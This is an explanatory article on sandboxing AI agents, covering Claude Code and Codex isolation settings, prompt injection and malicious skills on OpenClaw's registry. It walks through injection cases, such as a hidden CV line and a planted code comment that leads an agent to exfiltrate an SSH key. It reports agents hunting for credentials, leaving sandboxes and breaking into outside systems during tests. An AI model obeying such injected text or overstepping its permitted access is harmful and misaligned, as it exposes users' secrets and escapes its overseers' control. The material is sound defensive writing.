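# Sandboxing AI agents: configuration, integrity of software, data, context and memory, and limits on permitted actions

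## Agents, sandboxes and the parts whose integrity matters

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. Unlike a chatbot built on the same model, which only answers with text, an agent can run commands, edit files, read web pages, send email and keep notes for later sessions. Sandboxing an agent means running it in an environment that restricts which files, networks and other resources its programs can reach, regardless of what those programs do.

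Sandboxing is much older than agents. Operating systems have kept users and programs apart since people first shared a computer. Agents add a new difficulty because nobody specifies their actions in advance, and they take some of their direction from what they read. An agent with flawless software can still do damage if someone has tampered with its settings, the documents it consults or its stored notes. The operator therefore has to confine the agent, keep those inputs trustworthy, and decide which actions it may take without asking.

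Many developers do not even sandbox their agents. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox. The respondents came from the author's professional contacts, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech forums, so the figure is only a rough indication.

### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of a large language model (LLM) agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The harness is the ordinary software around the model that builds the model's input, runs the tool calls the model outputs and enforces limits. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the runtime environment that hosts an agent's memory, skills and tool connections. The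 model only receives and produces text, so the harness, or a program it started, carries out every action the agent takes on the computer.

Suppose a developer types, "The test for the date parser fails. Fix it." *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. For this request, they are roughly as follows.

1. The harness assembles the first input. It contains general instructions for the model, a list of the available tools, a description of the file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user, the name of the current folder and, last, the developer's request.
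2. The model produces a tool call, a structured piece of text that asks the harness to run the tests.
3. The harness runs them and appends the output, error message included, to the input.
4. The model, working from this longer input, asks for the file that contains the date parser. The harness appends the file's contents.
5. The model produces an edit, which the harness writes to disk, and then asks for the tests again. They pass.
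6. The model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. The loop ends and the developer has control again.

The context window is all the text the model can use when it chooses its next action. Its length is limited, and Bolin notes that an agent could reach the limit by making hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. When a conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. The model no longer receives any instructions that the shorter version leaves out.

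General-purpose agents run the same loop inside a larger one. In the systems that Pirch and colleagues examined, the harness waits for an event such as an incoming message or a timer, loads stored memories that seem relevant, and then queries the model.

### Why instructions and data arrive as the same kind of text

By the fourth step of the example, the context window holds OpenAI's instructions, the developer's request, a program's error message, and a source file that a stranger may have written. These texts differ greatly in authority. Codex attaches a role to each item, and Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have. But that weight is only a matter of degree, and the model still processes everything as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), from which it predicts the next token.

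*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and badly written websites executed them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to receive instructions and data separately.

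Prompt injection exploits that absence. It is text within material an agent reads that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection when, as here, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will find it. In the failing-test example, the attacker could put the text in a comment in the source file.

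Developers can make injection rarer by training models to give priority to genuine instructions, marking outside content as data and scanning for suspicious passages. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that attacks on the company's Claude Opus 4.7 in one benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. An attacker who can plant text in many places or try repeatedly has a success rate closer to the second figure. David C doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem inside the model, and advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that a less privileged outsider can trick into using its privileges.

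### Four causes of harm

Injection needs an attacker, but agents also do harm without one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about a feature of the company's coding agent, distinguishes four causes of harm.

Four causes can lead an agent to do things its user would not approve. The first is overeagerness, in which the agent understands what the user wants but goes too far. One agent in Anthropic's internal incident log met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching the machine for other credentials. The second is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, such as by taking a shared resource for a test copy. In a plausible example from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which may have been a colleague's. The third is prompt injection. The fourth is a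 misaligned model, which in the standard case pursues a goal of its own.

When Anthropic introduced the feature, it wrote that it did not see the fourth cause in practice, but that now needs some revision. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, and judged the behavior misaligned. The models had acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence about their surroundings in ways that favored continuing. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, but "overeager" understates what the models did, and the first and fourth causes look less distinct than they do in the list.

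A defense that depends on knowing the cause beforehand is weak if even the developer has trouble assigning one afterwards. Confinement does not require knowing the cause. As Anthropic points out, an agent cannot leak credentials that never entered its sandbox, whether a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker prompted the attempt. Prasakis designs for an agent that is already hostile and has full control inside the sandbox, and calls the reason for its hostility "immaterial to the threat model". Pirch and colleagues borrow the same stance from operating systems, which must stay secure even when a user has been fooled.

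The cause still affects how hard the agent tries to get past the boundary. An agent that has made a mistake usually stops at the first refusal. Anthropic observes that more capable models are better at finding unexpected routes around restrictions, and has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task. A limit that is adequate against accidents may be too weak to stop an agent that looks for a way around it.

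A sandbox does not prevent harm within its boundary. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* warns its engineers that a sandboxed agent can still misuse a service it is allowed to contact, and that isolation does not show whether the agent's code is safe to ship.

### Kinds of isolation, and what each one shares with the host

A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimize the mechanisms that users share, since each one is a potential information path between them. The isolation methods now used for agents differ mainly in how much they leave shared.

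Sandboxes that only limit a process leave the user with the most software to trust. The agent's programs run directly on the host, and the host's kernel refuses some of their requests. On Linux, Landlock restricts the files and network ports a process may use, and seccomp filters its system calls. Seatbelt works similarly on macOS. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two Linux mechanisms with a supervisor, an outside program that decides cases no fixed rule can cover, such as whether to allow a particular web request. The sandbox adds only about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, but the user has to trust the host's kernel, the supervisor and the harness. Wang and Zheng place kernel flaws outside the sandbox's scope, and they acknowledge that some of its resource limits work better against buggy code than against code written to exhaust the machine's resources.

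A container gives programs their own view of the machine, with a separate file tree, process list and network. The host's kernel maintains that view, and the container shares that kernel with everything else on the machine. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug that affects one container affects all of them. Attackers have escaped from containers through kernel flaws, according to the University of Cambridge guide. A container may not always be better than a tight set of process limits, since both depend on the same kernel and on careful configuration.

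A user-space kernel is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program between the confined program and the host's kernel. The best-known example is gVisor, which intercepts each system call and handles it with its own reimplementation of Linux. When a confined program requests its process number, gVisor looks it up in its own table without involving the host's kernel. For requests that require the host, gVisor makes a restricted set of calls to the host's kernel. The user has to trust gVisor's code, the small part of the host's kernel that those calls reach, and the processor. An attacker would need to exploit both kernels, which have no code in common. The drawback is that confined programs cannot use Linux features that gVisor lacks.

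A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and the processor's hardware helps to keep it separate. An agent that took over this kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on the host. The hypervisor, the virtual devices it provides and the processor remain shared. Virtual machines have a reputation for being slow and heavy, which stripped-down versions (microVMs) have partly overcome. A stronger boundary does not always mean a slower start. Wang and Zheng list a start-up time of about 100 milliseconds for the microVM system Firecracker, against about 200 for gVisor and 300 for a Docker container.

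An agent on separate hardware does not share a processor with the systems it is isolated from. This matters because one program can sometimes infer another's secrets from traces left in a shared processor, a leak called a side channel. According to gVisor's documentation, gVisor does not stop such attacks and is similar to a virtual machine in this respect. With a separate computer, security depends on its remaining connections, including the network, the services it may call and the systems that administer it.

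All of this concerns the host. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also classifies isolation by the tools a model may use and the outside systems it can reach over a network. A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the laptop it runs on, but not other people's computers.

### Integrity, and the five things to protect

Integrity means that only those entitled to change something have changed it. Saltzer and Schroeder treated unauthorized modification as a separate violation from unauthorized reading, and noted that an intruder need not see the information he alters. This applies to agents too, since someone who adds a line to a document an agent will read may gain influence over files he could never open himself. Provenance, a record of where something came from and who has changed it, lets people check its integrity later.

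Two more of their principles apply throughout this subject. Least privilege gives every program and user only the access the job requires. In an example from Pirch and colleagues, a weather add-on does not need to read private email. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This principle is harder to follow, because missing a single route is enough to violate it. For instance, the sandbox description Codex gives its model covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and Bolin notes that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

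For an agent, five things need this protection.

- Configuration includes the permission rules, the list of reachable websites and the standing instructions. The sandbox itself depends on it, since whoever can edit the rules can widen them.
- Software includes the harness, its tools, and any packages or add-ons. A user can inspect a locally installed tool and fix its version. A tool on someone else's server, Anthropic cautions, can change after the user has approved it.
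- Retrieved data is whatever the agent fetches: web pages, emails, files, search results. Checking the tool that fetches a document does not check the document.
- Context is the text in front of the model at a given step, so its integrity depends on what the harness admits, how it labels each piece and what it removes. All four general-purpose agents that Pirch and colleagues tested mixed trusted and untrusted material in one context.
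- Memory consists of the notes that the harness loads again in later sessions. An injected instruction that reaches them returns each time the agent starts.

Damage to one of these parts can spread to the others. For example, when an agent reads a doctored web page, the page's instructions enter its context, and a summary can carry them into memory. If the agent has permission to edit its own settings, it may then change its configuration. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that prompt injection, misuse of tools and poisoned memory often share one structural cause, in which content that should have remained data crosses a boundary and begins to control the agent. They classify each incident by the first boundary that failed, which is also a sensible place to start the repair.

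## File and network limits in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI, often run on a developer's own computer, alongside the developer's passwords, keys and other projects. Both can confine the commands they run, using process limits that the operating system enforces. Codex does this by default, but according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on, either by typing `/sandbox` or in a settings file.

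Anthropic and OpenAI offer sandboxing partly so that their agents ask users for permission less often. Without it, Claude Code asks before it runs most commands, and a user who approves requests all day may stop reading them. Inside a sandbox, the agent can run ordinary commands without asking, because the limits apply regardless of what a command does. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Anthropic does not describe the users or their tasks, and the figure does not measure how many attacks a sandbox would stop.

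### How Claude Code confines a command

With the sandbox on, Claude Code runs each shell command under bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS. Bubblewrap uses namespaces, the Linux feature behind containers, to limit which files and networks the command can access. A Seatbelt profile lists what the command may do.

Any program that a command starts inherits the operating system's limits on that command, which matters because even "run the tests" may start dozens of other programs. Claude Code's permission rules are applied to the text of a command before it runs, and the text may not reveal everything the command will do. The operating system's limits apply to the program while it runs.

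By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added, but it can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so users have to name the ones they want to protect.

The network limit is stricter. A sandboxed command has no direct route to the internet, so it has to go through a proxy that Claude Code runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. A command that needs to download a package does so in the following steps.

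1. The package manager sends its request to the proxy, because Claude Code has set the standard variables that tell programs to use one.
2. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the user's lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty.
3. If the host is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up its address. It refuses the connection if the name leads only to a local address, such as a private service on the user's own machine.
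4. If the host is on neither list, the command usually waits while a person or an automatic reviewer decides. In the mode that skips permission checks, the proxy lets the connection through. A setting called `strictAllowlist` makes it refuse unlisted hosts in every mode.

Programs that ignore the proxy variables, including most database drivers, cannot connect at all, even to an allowed host. This is inconvenient but safe.

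The proxy relies on the hostname that the program supplies and by default does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot distinguish a routine request from one that carries a stolen file. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out. The filter can also have bugs. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes a since-patched flaw in Claude Code's network filter that could have let an attacker extract data.

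### What the Claude Code sandbox leaves out

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it and follow the permission rules instead. Hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. Local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that give the agent extra tools, run the same way.

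If a developer blocks a folder with the sandbox setting `denyRead`, sandboxed commands can't read it, but the built-in Read tool still can. A permission rule that denies Read is the better choice because Claude Code also applies it to the sandbox.

Some shell commands run outside the sandbox too. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may ask to rerun it outside. Users can also list commands that always run outside, which they may need for tools that don't work within the limits, such as Docker. Anthropic advises keeping these exceptions narrow. If the list includes a script that the agent can edit, the agent controls what runs with the user's full access.

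If the sandbox cannot start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. The same happens on Windows unless the user runs Claude Code inside the Linux subsystem. The setting `failIfUnavailable` makes Claude Code exit instead.

Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work. A container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime can enclose the whole Claude Code process, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. The sandbox runtime applies bubblewrap or Seatbelt to an entire program.

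### Sandbox mode and approval policy in Codex

OpenAI divides control of Codex into two settings. The sandbox mode determines what the agent's commands can technically do, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three common values for each.

| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | `read-only` | The agent can inspect files, but needs approval to edit them or run commands |
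| | `workspace-write` | The agent can also edit files in the workspace and run routine commands there |
| | `danger-full-access` | No file or network limits |
| Approval policy | `untrusted` | Codex asks before it runs any command outside a trusted set |
| | `on-request` | Codex works inside the sandbox and asks when it needs to go beyond it |
| | `never` | Codex does not ask |

The two settings are independent, so `never` can be restrictive or permissive. With `read-only`, the agent can only read files and cannot request further access, while with `danger-full-access` it has no limits. Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for a folder under version control, and `read-only` for other folders, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

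In its default local mode, Codex runs commands without network access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate, easily confused switches. The first allows unrestricted outbound network access. The second, which is off by default, turns on a proxy that enforces a list of domains. If a user turns on the first switch and writes a domain list but forgets the second, the agent still has unrestricted internet access.

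An offline Codex agent can still encounter injected instructions, because its web search tool works separately from the network setting. By default the tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to malicious live pages. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

OpenAI is testing a successor to the sandbox modes. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that combine file and network rules under one name and can block reading as well as writing. For instance, a profile can deny access to the folder that holds a user's login keys. The old and new settings do not combine, so if an old `sandbox_mode` line remains in any configuration file that Codex loads, Codex normally follows that line and ignores the default profile, including its rules for blocking files.

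### Installing software before the agent starts

Codex can also run in containers that OpenAI manages. A cloud task usually needs packages from the internet before it can run a project's tests, but an agent with internet access can leak the project's code. OpenAI therefore splits the task into two phases.

In the first phase, setup scripts install the software. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says these scripts have full internet access. They can also use any secrets the user has configured, such as a password for a private package registry. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access. Without that access, the agent can use the installed packages but cannot download anything or send data out.

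The setup phase is the weak point of this design, since a malicious package could run while both the secrets and the network are available. Users also have to anticipate everything the agent will need. If the agent needs the internet later, they can enable it for the second phase, and OpenAI recommends allowing only the necessary domains and types of request. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, all outbound traffic passes through a proxy.

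### An injected instruction meets both limits

Suppose that, in the earlier example of the failing test, an attacker has planted a comment in the source file. The comment tells the agent to read the developer's private SSH key, which lets anyone who has it log in to the developer's servers, and to send the key to a website. The agent follows the instruction while Claude Code's sandbox is on with its default settings.

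1. The agent requests a command that prints the key. The command succeeds, because the default settings let it read files in the developer's home folder. If the developer had blocked the folder containing the key, the operating system would have refused.
2. The harness adds the key to the context window. The key also goes to the company that runs the model, along with the rest of the context, which the sandbox does nothing to prevent.
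3. The agent requests a command that sends the key to the attacker's website. The command can only go through the proxy, and the website is not on the allowed list. The proxy either refuses or waits for a decision.

In this case the file limit has not protected the key, so its protection depends entirely on the network limit and on whoever decides whether to allow new hosts. Codex also restricts file writes and leaves the network off by default, so its agent would have to ask for network access at the third step.

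With only the file limit, the third step succeeds and the attacker gets the key. Blocking access to the key's folder would protect the key, but the agent could still send out anything else it can read, including the source code it is working on.

With only the network limit, the agent cannot contact the website from inside the sandbox, but it can write to any file that the developer can. It could change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, and that program could send the key. Anthropic concludes that effective sandboxing needs both limits. It advises users who add a writable folder, an allowed domain or an exempt command to check that the addition does not undo a restriction set by the other limit.

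All of this assumes the agent uses shell commands. If it uses Claude Code's built-in tools to read the key and contact the website, neither sandbox limit applies, and only the permission rules restrict the agent.

### Files the agent must not write

A coding agent needs to write to the project folder, but that folder may contain files that other programs read as settings or run as commands. An agent that can edit its own settings may grant itself new permissions or add a hook, which is a script that runs automatically, outside the sandbox. A terminal runs the commands in shell startup files whenever it opens, and the version-control program Git runs its own hooks at moments such as a commit. If the agent can write any of these files, its text may later run as a program with the user's full access.

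Both products therefore protect certain paths inside folders that are otherwise writable. Claude Code's list includes its settings, skills and hooks, the project's shell startup files, the settings folders of two common code editors, and Git's hooks and configuration. Users can remove this protection only by turning off the file limit altogether, not by explicitly allowing writes to a listed path. On Linux, if a protected file does not exist yet, the sandbox puts an empty read-only file in its place while a command runs, so the command cannot create its own version.

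Codex makes the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders in the workspace read-only, including everything in them. Protecting all of `.git` is simpler than protecting only hooks and configuration, but the agent then cannot make a commit without leaving the sandbox, because a commit has to write to that folder.

Unlike allowlists, these lists let the agent write to everything in the folder except what the sandbox's developers thought to name, so the developers have to anticipate every file that an outside program might trust. In 2026, the company Pillar Security found that trusted programs outside a sandbox may act on files written inside it, as The Next Web reports in *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

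On macOS, Anthropic's sandbox runtime checks the protected paths whenever a program tries to write. On Linux, it builds the list of protected paths once, at launch, so the list does not cover files in a repository that the agent downloads or creates later. Anthropic advises users to review those files, and any other paths they left writable, after an unattended run.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

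Each Claude Code cloud session runs in a new virtual machine with a fresh copy of the project, so the session can't expose the SSH key on the developer's laptop. But the agent still has to send its work to GitHub, where many developers store their code, and GitHub requires a credential.

Anthropic keeps the developer's real GitHub token in a second proxy outside the virtual machine. The Git program inside the machine has only a limited credential, which the proxy verifies when the agent pushes changes. The proxy also checks that the changes are going to the session's own branch, then attaches the real token and forwards the request. *Configure cloud environments* adds that requests to GitHub's API can reach only the repositories attached to the session. An attacker who controls the agent can still put bad code on the session's branch, so someone has to review the code before using it elsewhere.

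Other credentials are not handled this way. The cloud service has no dedicated store for secrets, and any command the agent runs can read the environment variables a user sets. Anthropic tells users not to put passwords or keys in these variables.

The network settings also block less traffic than their names suggest. At the "None" level, the GitHub proxy and the connection to Anthropic's service still work. So do any connectors the user has enabled, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers and bypasses the session's list of allowed domains.

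Codex's cloud design removes secrets before the agent starts, so the agent cannot misuse them. However, if a project's tests need a database password stored as a secret, they cannot access it during the agent phase. A proxy avoids this trade-off by adding the secret to approved outgoing requests without placing it in the agent's environment. OpenAI recommends this arrangement for a separate product, its Agents API.

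Claude Code offers a local version of the same idea, called masking. A sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of the credential, and the sandbox's proxy substitutes the real value in requests to permitted hosts. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, and decryption is still an experimental feature. On macOS, Claude Code cannot mask credential files, so it blocks access to them.

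Masking part of a file also depends on a search pattern that locates the secret. If the pattern finds nothing, the whole file stays readable by default on Linux. Anthropic recommends changing that default to a block if the pattern might miss a secret.

### Settings imposed by administrators

An organization may not want each developer to choose these limits, and it has even more reason not to let downloaded projects set them. A project can include its own Claude Code settings file, with settings that weaken the sandbox. Until release 2.1.285, that file could let the agent retry commands outside the sandbox even if the user had turned this off in their personal settings. Project files can no longer override that choice.

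Administrators can require the sandbox for everyone, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and forbid retrying commands outside it. When they forbid retries, Claude Code also ignores settings in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox.

Developers can still loosen some of these limits themselves. Claude Code combines lists from different settings files, so a developer can add entries to an administrator's list unless the administrator has locked it. Administrators can lock the lists of allowed domains and of exceptions to blocked reading, but not the lists of writable folders or of commands that run outside the sandbox. Developers can also open an ordinary terminal and run anything they like, so the controls restrain the agent more than they restrain a determined employee.

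In Codex, administrators set requirements that users cannot override. OpenAI (2026) has published the requirements it uses for its own staff. These rule out full access by permitting only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, and they restrict web search to OpenAI's index. The network policy allows a short list of domains, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com and requires approval for unfamiliar destinations. OpenAI also lets some common commands, such as those that display proposed code changes, run outside the sandbox without approval. It keeps logs of approvals, tool results and network decisions, which its security team consults when other software reports unusual activity.

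Codex's newer permission profiles let administrators be stricter. Once an administrator lists the profiles that users may select, Codex blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds later. Anthropic has no equivalent network control for Claude Code's cloud environments. Administrators can offer shared environments, but they cannot impose one list of allowed domains on every member's sessions.

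## Software integrity: malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's skill registry

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and can connect to email, calendars and messaging accounts. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, which anyone can publish on the ClawHub registry. In early 2026 security researchers found hundreds of malicious skills there. File and network limits can reduce the harm such a skill does, but the user has still installed an attacker's software and given it the agent's access.

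### What the audits found

At the start of February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. The researcher Oren Yomtov carried out the audit using an OpenClaw bot and checked every finding, though Koi gives little detail about how the bot screened the skills. By 16 February Koi's count had risen to 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

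The ClawHavoc skills posed as ordinary tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube summarizers. Their setup instructions led users to install malware, which stole passwords and keys.

Snyk, another security company, reported a much lower number the same week, confirming 76 malicious skills among 3,984 (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026, *Technical Report*). Snyk counted only skills its researchers had checked by hand, and they had not had time to check everything their scanners flagged. The scanners reported at least one critical problem in 534 skills, or 13.4%, so the two audits' findings may be closer than their headline numbers. Eight of the 76 were still available to download when Snyk published its report.

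*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent skills, at one point gives a higher figure, a "36.8% malicious-skill rate". That number comes from Snyk's count of skills with a security flaw of any severity, which includes careless handling of passwords by honest developers.

### What the registry changed

OpenClaw's creator first added a way for users to report suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink. OpenClaw then began sending every published skill to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines. ClawHub packs the skill's files into one bundle and computes its fingerprint. If VirusTotal has no analysis for that fingerprint, ClawHub uploads the bundle, and a language model examines its scripts and instructions. ClawHub blocks skills that the analysis labels malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and approves the rest automatically. It also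 rescans every active skill daily.

OpenClaw called the arrangement "not a silver bullet". Between February and May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. One had passed the automated audit even though it used the same kind of false setup instructions as the ClawHavoc skills. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

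On 1 June OpenClaw announced a stricter process for checking skills, developed with the chip company NVIDIA. ClawHub previously published a skill while the scan was still running, but now completes the checks first. An AI reviewer classifies each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, based on the results of three scanners and the skill's origin and history. Each published skill also has a Skill Card, which records who published it, where it came from and what it can do. ClawHub verifies these details itself, so users do not have to rely on the publisher's description. Unit 42's five cases predate this process, so they do not show how well it works.

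### Why a skill is both code and instructions

A skill is a folder whose main file, `SKILL.md`, explains in ordinary language how to do a task. The folder may also contain scripts. The harness gives the model a short description of each installed skill and loads the full text into the context window when a skill seems relevant to the task. The model then decides which tools to call. The text therefore directs the agent much as code directs a conventional program, though less predictably. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls in different contexts.

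A reviewer has to compare a skill's scripts with its instructions. Suppose a skill contains a script that uploads a file to an address. The script is harmless by itself, and many backup programs do the same. The instructions determine which file the agent uploads and where it goes, so someone who checks only the script will find an ordinary upload tool. Someone who reads only the instructions may see a reasonable request to back up some notes and not notice that the script sends other files too.

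Many skills have no code to check. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, covers 67,453 skills, and only about 10% of the entries include code files. The 76 malicious skills that Snyk confirmed all did contain malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that the injected text can prepare the agent to accept code that a person would reject.

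Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compared the registry's three scanners. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, a second scanner searches for dangerous patterns in code and text, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines what a skill instructs the agent to do and what access it needs. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner.

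Much of that disagreement comes from SkillSpector, which flagged nearly half the registry, including a third of the skills rated clean in the final review. Its warnings often concern broad access that a skill may legitimately need, so ClawHub displays them without blocking the skill.

The study also reports that, of the 206 skills that received a malicious verdict, VirusTotal flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%. This comparison is misleading because SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the skills and flagged all 14 of the others. A language model that had been given the scanners' output produced the verdicts, so the data cannot establish how many malicious skills any scanner missed.

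### Tools that change after approval

A skill can become harmful after it has been reviewed, most simply when its publisher releases a harmful update. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a family of skills on another registry, skills.sh, that gathered installs while harmless. Attackers added malicious content on 11 July 2026, and by 2 August the registry's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. That total includes installs from before the change and repeated installs by the same users, so the number of victims is unknown. According to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, the skills disappeared from the registry within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure, but users had to delete installed copies by hand.

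A skill's behavior can also change while its files stay the same, if it fetches instructions or data from a website each time it runs. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a security firm published a harmless skill, waited until it had passed the marketplaces' checks, and then replaced the content behind a link in it. One of Unit 42's five skills offered financial advice based on a product list from the publisher's server, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any time without touching the installed skill.

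Some skills use this design without malicious intent. Moltbook, a website for agents, supplied a skill that regularly checked for a new version and replaced its own instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that whoever ran the site could have used this to take control of its users' agents, which they say numbered 1.5 million. They advise developers to make skills self-contained and leave updates to the registry.

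Tool servers have the same problem. An MCP server sends the agent a written description of each tool, and the model may treat that description as an instruction. If the server is remote, its operator can change both the description and the code behind it. A local server is an ordinary software package and can hide malicious code in the same ways as any other package. Xygeni's *SkillLeak, Browser Credential Theft via MCP Skill* describes an MCP package with 71 normal-looking versions and a harmless installation step. A skill bundled inside it decrypted the passwords saved in the user's browser. An agent that installs its packages before it starts work, as Codex does in the cloud, can still install a package like this.

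### Pinning a version by its hash

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and no one has publicly shown a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. To pin a skill, a user records the hash of a version they have reviewed, and the installer rejects anything that does not match. Pinning only the version number is weaker, because some registries let a publisher publish different files under the same version number.

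Suppose a company wants to use version 1.4 of a skill that reads invoices.

1. On Monday an employee reviews the skill and records the hash of the whole bundle.
2. On Thursday an attacker steals the publisher's password and replaces the files with a version that sends copies of the invoices elsewhere.
3. On Friday a new laptop downloads the skill. The installer computes the hash, finds that it differs from Monday's and stops.

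Suppose the skill was already malicious on Monday and the employee missed it. Friday's download matches the pinned hash, so the installer accepts it, and every laptop receives the same malicious skill. Pinning the hash would not have protected a user who chose a ClawHavoc skill.

A matching hash proves only that the files haven't changed since someone recorded the hash. It doesn't cover anything the skill fetches when it runs, so pinning would not have stopped the change in Hoppe's example. Pinning also delays security fixes, since someone has to review each new version and record its hash.

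### Signatures and build provenance

With a signed release, the publisher uses a private key to sign the hash of the files, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The same public key works for new versions, so users don't have to record each hash. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved those exact files, but not that the person was honest or competent, or that the key had not been stolen. Malware signed by a malicious publisher will therefore still pass the check.

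A skill's signature also has to cover every file in it. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported on fake coding skills that used a genuine, validly signed program to load malware. The program's signature did not cover the skill's other files. NVIDIA signs every file in the skills it publishes in its own catalog. When Koc and colleagues described ClawHub's process at the end of May, ClawHub had proposed signing skills but was not yet doing so.

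Build provenance is a signed record, issued by a build service, of the source code and steps used to make a package. Without it, a reviewer may read clean source code on GitHub while users install a package built from different code. Provenance can expose that substitution if the installer checks the record against the expected source and build service, but it cannot show that the source is safe. It is most useful for tool servers and the harness, which developers often compile or bundle before release. A skill that consists of a text file has little to build, so the useful record is the repository and revision it came from.

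Model files also need protection if a user runs the model on their own hardware. A signature on the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behavior, lets the user detect whether anyone has replaced or altered them since the developer signed them. It does not show whether the training data contained something that makes the model misbehave in certain situations. Nobody can inspect billions of weights the way reviewers can read a skill's instructions. Files in some older formats can also run code when a program loads the model, so a signed file from an untrustworthy developer may be dangerous even before the model produces any text.

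### Inventories and private mirrors

A component inventory lists the software an organization uses. For agents, it should include models, skills and tool servers as well as ordinary packages. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* recommends a tool that compiles one. An inventory is useful after someone discovers a compromise, because when a registry deletes a malicious skill, the administrator can look up which machines still have it. It does not prevent attacks by itself, and a listed component may still be malicious. The inventory must record exact versions or hashes to distinguish a clean copy from a later, altered one, and it quickly goes out of date if agents can install skills themselves, as OpenClaw can.

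A private mirror is stricter. The organization copies approved versions into its own registry and blocks its agents from installing anything else. A misspelled name then produces an error instead of installing an attacker's look-alike, and agents cannot install a new version until a reviewer approves it. This would probably have prevented most of the ClawHavoc infections if the reviewers had read the setup instructions and not relied on a clean virus scan.

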